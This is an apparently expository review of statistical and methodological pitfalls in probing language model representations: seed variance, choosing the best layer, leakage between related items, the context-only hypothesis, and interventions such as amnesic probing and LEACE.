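Researchers can estimate such an interval without knowing ρ by bootstrapping whole groups. They draw groups at random with replacement, recompute the score and repeat this thousands of times. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use tools, resampled families of related scenarios to assess how well probes could identify unsafe responses. In one set of results, 3,491 of the 10,000 resamples contained only safe or only unsafe responses, so the researchers could not compute balanced accuracy for them. That is a sign of too few independent families, and *PRISM* warns that even narrow intervals from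 the remaining resamples are limited evidence.

Related items cause a more serious problem when some are in the training data and others in the test data. The probe can then classify a test item correctly because it was trained on a near-copy. This raises the score itself, and a larger test set doesn't correct it. Putting each group of related items entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set prevents this. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), on how language models represent the correctness of answers, keeps all examples of a question in the same set. Acharya and colleagues do the same for each word.

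How broadly to define a group depends on the claim. In Acharya and colleagues' study, test words never appear in training, but a test word's final token may appear in a different training word. They point out that a probe could therefore learn the last letter of that token without learning anything general about spelling. Wu and Wei split their true and false statements by relation, so a probe trained on statements about birthplaces, for example, might be tested on statements about political parties. A high score on such a split is better evidence that the probe has found something the statements share.

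Small studies often use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts, or folds, and uses each once as the test set. Every item contributes to the final score, but the probes for different folds share most of their training data, so the usual formulas for a single test set no longer apply exactly. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) checked how much this matters by running its whole procedure on random noise in place of activations. To allow for the variation it found, its significance test uses a standard deviation 1.4 times the theoretical one. A result two theoretical standard deviations above chance would normally pass a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, but after this correction it is only 1.43 standard deviations above chance and fails.

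### Training the probe more than once

A probe's score also depends on random choices in its training, such as its starting weights, which researchers control with a number called a seed. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained probes for a study of syntax in current language models with three seeds. For Qwen3-0.6B, the results were:

| Version | Seed 1729 | Seed 2718 | Seed 3141 |
|---|---|---|---|
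| Base model | 93.8 | 93.8 | 89.6 |
| After instruction training | 83.3 | 81.2 | 89.6 |

The base model seems to represent the property much better with two of the seeds, but there is no difference with the other. A paper that used only one seed could therefore have reported either result.

The accuracies in that study are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 items. If so, each item accounts for 2.1 percentage points, and an accuracy of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points from sampling alone. Averaging over more seeds would not reduce this error, since every seed would be tested on the same items.

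Scores often vary less than this between seeds. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the standard deviation of the probes' AUROC across three seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. But it rose to about 0.20 for two of the models when the researchers tested probes on a different dataset from the one used for training.

Some of the variation reflects real differences between probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that non-linear probes in particular varied a lot with the seed, and that choosing the best seed on separate validation data also improved the results on test data. Choosing the best seed is sensible when building a monitor, but in a comparison with a baseline, the baseline's probe should get the same number of attempts. Otherwise, the gain from the extra attempts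 will look like a property of the network.

### Reporting the best of many layers

Researchers often probe every layer and report the highest score. This score tends to be too high, because a layer can come first partly by luck.

Suppose that 12 layers all have a true accuracy of 86.9, and that each measured score has a standard error of about 1 point. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 12 scores would on average be 1.63 standard errors, or about 1.7 points, above the true accuracy. Researchers usually test all layers on the same items, so the errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of layers, the bias is about 0.75 points. That would account for most of the 0.9-point advantage in the worked example if the researcher had tried 12 layers of the trained network and only one of the untrained network.

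The bias also grows with the number of layers to choose from. Liu and colleagues compared the best layer of ELMo, whose original version has two LSTM layers above its word vectors, with the best layer of BERT-large, which has 24. BERT-large therefore had more chances of scoring high by luck, though this would matter little on a large test set.

An ordinary confidence interval for the best-scoring layer doesn't correct the bias from selecting that layer. *PRISM* states that its intervals describe individual layers and don't account for the search for the best one. The simplest solution is to choose the layer on validation data and then score only that layer on the test data.

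Researchers with too little data for a separate validation set can choose the layer inside cross-validation. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 layers in each of 16 models and, for each test fold, chose the layer that did best on the other folds. Reporting the best layer's accuracy instead would have given results 0.1 to 1.9 points higher, depending on the task. Their correction is incomplete, as they acknowledge, because the training data for the probes scored on the other folds included the test fold. A fully nested procedure would set the test fold aside before training any of the probes used to choose a layer.

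*The Confidence Manifold* chooses layers by their average AUROC on held-out folds and describes this as preventing leakage. This method avoids favouring layers where the probe merely fits its training data. But if a study reports the same average as the chosen layer's score, that score is biased upwards, because the study used the same held-out items to choose the layer.

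## What a score above its baseline does not show

Even when a probe clearly beats a suitable baseline and the gap is too large to be chance, the comparison does not establish that the representation contains the structure the labels describe, such as a sentence's grammatical tree. It also does not establish that the network uses this information to produce its output. Researchers often draw one or both of these conclusions from such a result.

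### A probe may need only the neighbouring words

A common argument for the claim about structure is that the probe receives one word's vector at a time. It can't compare words, so if it still predicts a word's grammatical role, the network must already have computed that role.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) object in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that the vector may encode the identities of neighbouring words. A probe can then learn from its training examples that a word between "the" and "barked" is usually a noun, even if the network does not represent nouns at all.

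To see how much of the surrounding text a vector contains, they trained small MLP probes to name the word at a fixed distance from the current one. There were 8,282 possible answers and about 43,000 training examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using BERT's best layer for each distance:

| Representation | The word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two away | Three away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
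| BERT, best layer | 84.8 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 81.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| ELMo, word vectors | 85.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |

ELMo's word vectors contain nothing about the rest of the sentence, so the last row shows how well a probe can guess from word co-occurrence alone. From a single BERT vector, a probe correctly predicts the next word 62.3 per cent of the time. Kunz and Kuhlmann consider these figures conservative, because a probe that misses the exact word may still predict a similar one, such as another form of the same verb. A similar word would be almost as useful for many grammatical tasks.

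Their alternative explanation, the context-only hypothesis, is that the probe learns its task using only the identity of the neighbouring words. They want any study that claims to have found linguistic structure to reject this hypothesis, as it would a null hypothesis in statistics. Their measurements show only that the hypothesis is possible, because they did not test how well a probe would do on grammatical tasks with the neighbouring words alone.

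The hypothesis could also explain why probes tend to do best on parts of speech in early layers and on sentence structure in middle ones. BERT's early layers are also the best for identifying adjacent words, and its middle layers are the best for identifying words two or three places away. The pattern across layers resembles the traditional order of grammatical analysis, but it may instead reflect the distance at which each layer's vectors are most useful for identifying other words.

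The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that, in current chat models, a word's vector almost certainly determines all the text up to that word. In principle, then, the vector always contains the information needed for a context-only explanation of a probe's score. But their algorithm for recovering the text needs the vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. Researchers have to measure how many of the preceding words a small probe can read in each model.

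### Four kinds of baseline that leave the hypothesis standing

Kunz and Kuhlmann review the baselines that earlier studies used and argue that a probe could beat all of them using only neighbouring words.

Random word vectors contain no information about neighbouring words, so a real representation can score higher just by including some. Control tasks have the same weakness. Their random labels depend only on the word itself, so information about its neighbours can help with the real task but not with the control task.

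Static word vectors and a network's own embedding layer are harder to beat, but they too contain only the word itself.

A network with random weights is the most serious of the four baselines because it mixes neighbouring words into each vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann object that its vectors may differ from the trained network's in more than grammatical structure. The trained network may compress the surrounding words better or keep different ones. It may also contain features that help with the task without representing the structure in question. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that we can't find an adequate baseline until we fully understand the network, and by then we would hardly need the probe.

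### Restricting the probe does not settle it either

Many researchers rely on a weak probe instead of a strong baseline. They reason that a probe with few weights or few training examples can't learn grammar by itself, so it can succeed only if the network has already learned it.

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested this on two tasks. In one, the probe classified the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. In the other, it predicted whether one of two words depends on the other. They compared BERT's layer 6, which did best on these tasks, with its embedding layer. They reduced the probe's hidden layer from 64 units to one, and the number of training examples from 4,096 to 64.

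Layer 6's lead over the embedding layer did not grow as the probe got weaker, though it should have if layer 6 represented the relations in a form that is easy to read. With the smallest hidden layers, the two scored almost the same. With little training data (up to 1,024 examples for naming relations and 512 for detecting them), the embedding layer was ahead. A brief look at the errors suggested that a probe first learns simple cues, such as how "the" relates to its noun, and that these are easier to pick up from the embeddings.

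The test with small hidden layers is weak, because a probe with a single hidden unit can hardly distinguish dozens of relations whatever its input. The results with few examples are harder to dismiss. A further experiment with ELMo shows how fragile such comparisons are. ELMo's word vectors scored below its layer 1 at every amount of training data. Kunz and Kuhlmann then doubled the length of each word vector by joining it to a copy of itself, which adds no information. The doubled vectors beat layer 1 with up to 2,048 examples. With all the training data, doubling made almost no difference (72.9 against 72.7 per cent), and layer 1 was far ahead at 85.7.

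Whether a trained model's lead grows or shrinks when the probe has fewer labels depends on the baseline, and these results seem to contradict Zhang and Bowman's because the two studies used different ones. With fewer labels, Zhang and Bowman's trained language model increased its lead over an untrained LSTM. But its lead over its own word vectors shrank, as in the results above, from 20.9 points on CCG supertags with all the labels to 15.7 with 1 per cent of them. Training had improved the word vectors too, so a probe could learn from them with few examples.

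### Two replies to the context-only hypothesis

In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, the untrained LSTMs preserved neighbouring words best but tagged worse than the best trained network. If tagging depended only on neighbouring words, the network that preserved them best should also have tagged best. Zhang and Bowman take the result as confirmation that the trained networks capture syntactic features beyond the identity of words.

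Their result does count against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which the probe uses only the exact identity of each neighbour. It does not rule out a looser version, because a trained network's vector may reveal what sort of word came before even if it doesn't reveal which word, and a probe can learn from the sort of word with far fewer examples.

The looser version implies much of what it was meant to rule out, because a vector that records "the previous word was some kind of determiner" already contains grammatical information. That information is about a neighbour's category, though, not the structure of the whole sentence. So the hypothesis remains a good objection to claims about grammatical trees, but a much weaker one to claims about parts of speech.

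Another reply is that a baseline can be useful without isolating the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that different random baselines are useful for answering different questions, and the same is true here. A researcher could give the probe the static vectors of a word and its three neighbours on each side, then use conditional probing to test whether BERT's vector adds anything. A gain would show that BERT's vector gives the probe something it can't get directly from those seven words. This might be information about more distant words, or a combination of the nearby ones that the probe couldn't learn to compute. The comparison would test the context-only hypothesis more directly than any of the four existing baselines, though a gain would not prove that BERT represents grammatical trees.

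Choosing the test sentences carefully can also help. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines structural probes, which transform a model's vectors so that the distances between them match the distances between words in the grammatical tree. On controlled sentences, these probes were more likely to link words that stood closer together, as one would expect if the probes relied partly on word order. They also represented deep structures poorly, but they still found grammatical links far more accurately than a linear baseline or the model's raw activations did. Closeness therefore probably doesn't explain most of the probes' success, though it seems to explain some of their mistakes.

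Kunz and Kuhlmann propose a more modest reading of probing scores, in which a representation contains features that make a task easier or harder to learn. Their data support the claim that relations between words are easier to learn from BERT's layer 6 than from its embeddings, given 4,096 examples, but not the claim that BERT contains dependency trees.

### A correctness probe that follows the model's preferences

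Neighbouring words are only one of the things a probe might detect instead of the property it is named after. For less clearly defined properties, such as whether an answer is correct, a likely candidate is the probability the model assigns to the answer.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They used two sets of training pairs. The model gave the correct answer much higher probability than the wrong one in the first set, and much lower probability in the second. Both sets used the same definition of "correct".

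They then tested all the probes on the same new questions and compared them with a simple rule that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability. Probes trained on the first set beat the rule in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while those trained on the second set did worse than the rule in all 12. In the second set, low probability was a reliable sign of a correct answer, and the probes evidently learned to use it. This shows only that probability was the easier cue to learn, and the models may still have a separate representation of correctness.

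Another of their experiments trained the probe only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model gave the higher probability. On school science questions, the probe then chose the correct answer 78.0 per cent of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50.0 per cent for the log-probability rule. A probe can therefore score 28 points above a reasonable baseline for correctness when it has learned only to detect which answers the model prefers, because the model usually prefers the right one.

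### Networks encode information they do not need

Even if a probe has found exactly the property it was meant to find, the network may not use that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on a task for which a property was useless and then probing for it.

Their task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The usual training set, MultiNLI, has 392,702 pairs. They kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help the network tell one answer from another. They call the result a control dataset. (A control task, by contrast, changes the labels on which the probe trains and leaves the network unchanged.) They built two more control datasets, one in which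 every subject was singular and one in which every object was.

They trained one version of each network on a control dataset and another on an ordinary sample of MultiNLI of the same size. Then they froze both versions and trained MLP probes on Conneau and colleagues' tasks for tense, subject number and object number, where the majority baseline is 50. The table gives the probes' accuracy. "Varied" means ordinary training data and "Constant" means the control dataset:

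| Network | Tense: varied | Constant | Subject: varied | Constant | Object: varied | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, largest values | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Networks trained with constant tense, which made tense useless for comparing sentences, encoded it almost as well as the ordinary versions. Their probing scores were at most 2.6 points lower, and in two cases they were higher. All of these networks scored more than 20 points above the majority baseline, so a researcher who probed only the ordinary versions might have concluded that they rely on tense to compare sentences.

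Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, the tense score for the LSTM with averaged states fell from 82.5 to 61.4. They then repeated the comparison with random starting vectors, and the same type of LSTM scored 63.8 after ordinary training and 63.1 after training with constant tense. Both scores are well above 50, so even without pretrained vectors the networks encoded some information about tense, whether or not it was useful.

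One weakness is that the researchers selected the sentences with a parser and simple rules, a procedure that agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 88 to 89 per cent of the time. The selection therefore probably includes some sentences with the wrong tense or number. Also, when the main verb's tense is held constant, other verbs can still vary in tense, and that variation could be useful.

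An artificial task avoids both problems. An LSTM had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings, so its presence was irrelevant to the answer. A probe on the trained LSTM could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. A smaller LSTM did about as well on the task, but the c was harder to detect. This suggests that networks with more capacity than a task needs retain irrelevant information.

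Large language models have a lot of spare capacity. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) probed 32 open-weight transformers for syntax and also gave them targeted tests of English grammar. The probing results did not predict how well the models scored on the grammar tests.

### Testing use by changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change the activations that carry it, run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes. They can remove the information or replace it with a different value.

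Probing scores often disagree with the results of replacing a network's vectors and checking whether its answer changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the objects' vectors, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the objects' vectors, but replacing them changed the answer.

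The best-known method based on removal is amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. In its simplest form, it takes a direction w that a linear probe has learned, scaled to length 1, and replaces each vector h with

h − (w·h)w

The probe's score w·h is then zero for every input. Other directions may still encode the property, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains new probes and removes their directions too, until probes no longer succeed.

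Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the original experiments on BERT and compared INLP with two newer methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE also removes few directions, and comes with a proof that no linear information about the labels remains. BERT's task was to predict each word of a text, and before any removal it got 94.1 per cent right. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, next to its accuracy when the researchers removed the same number of random directions:

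| Method | Dependency label (41) | Random | Part of speech (45) | Random | Part of speech (12) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 94.0 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 93.7 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

Using INLP to remove dependency labels cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1 to 8.7 per cent. This doesn't show that BERT uses the labels, because removing random directions cut accuracy even further. INLP had applied 779 projections to vectors with only 768 dimensions, so there can't have been much left of them. Mean projection removed only 41 directions and cut accuracy to 79.5 per cent. This smaller drop is better evidence that BERT uses the labels, because removing 41 random directions made almost no difference.

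The evidence still isn't conclusive. The random control matches the number of directions removed but not how much the vectors vary along them. Directions that separate parts of speech probably also help to separate individual words, and in this version of the experiment BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing information about the word's identity. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also added the correct labels back, and accuracy rose to about 97 per cent with either of the newer methods. That supports their view that the missing labels caused the drop, although a score above the original 94.1 per cent means that adding the labels did more than undo the removal.

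Removing information can also make it look less important than it is. LEACE guarantees only that linear probes will fail, so later layers may still be able to use the information in another form. Networks often have several routes to the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases, known as the hydra effect, in which removing a component changes nothing because others compensate. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the network did not use the information.

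The effect of removing a property also depends on the layer. In another repetition of amnesic probing on BERT, *LEACE* (2023) reports that removing part-of-speech information had only mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes, however, predict part of speech best at earlier layers. Either BERT makes little use of the information where it is easiest to read, or its later layers can compensate when the information is removed early.

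Replacing a value avoids some of these problems. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock". They either removed the subject's number from BERT's vector or changed it from singular to plural. Separate probes then checked whether the intervention had worked and whether it had left the number of the other noun, "keys", unchanged. At every layer, changing the number was more reliable than removing it, though no method was reliable at all layers. One plausible reason is that BERT has processed many plural subjects but never one without a number, so its later layers may respond to the unfamiliar input rather than to the missing information.

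Even when a change to the activations affects the output, researchers still have to work out what they changed. Yu and colleagues built a vector from the average difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to the activations of a four-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model. The vector strengthened the model's existing preference on each question, whether that was for the correct answer or the wrong one, so it affected the output without making answers more correct.
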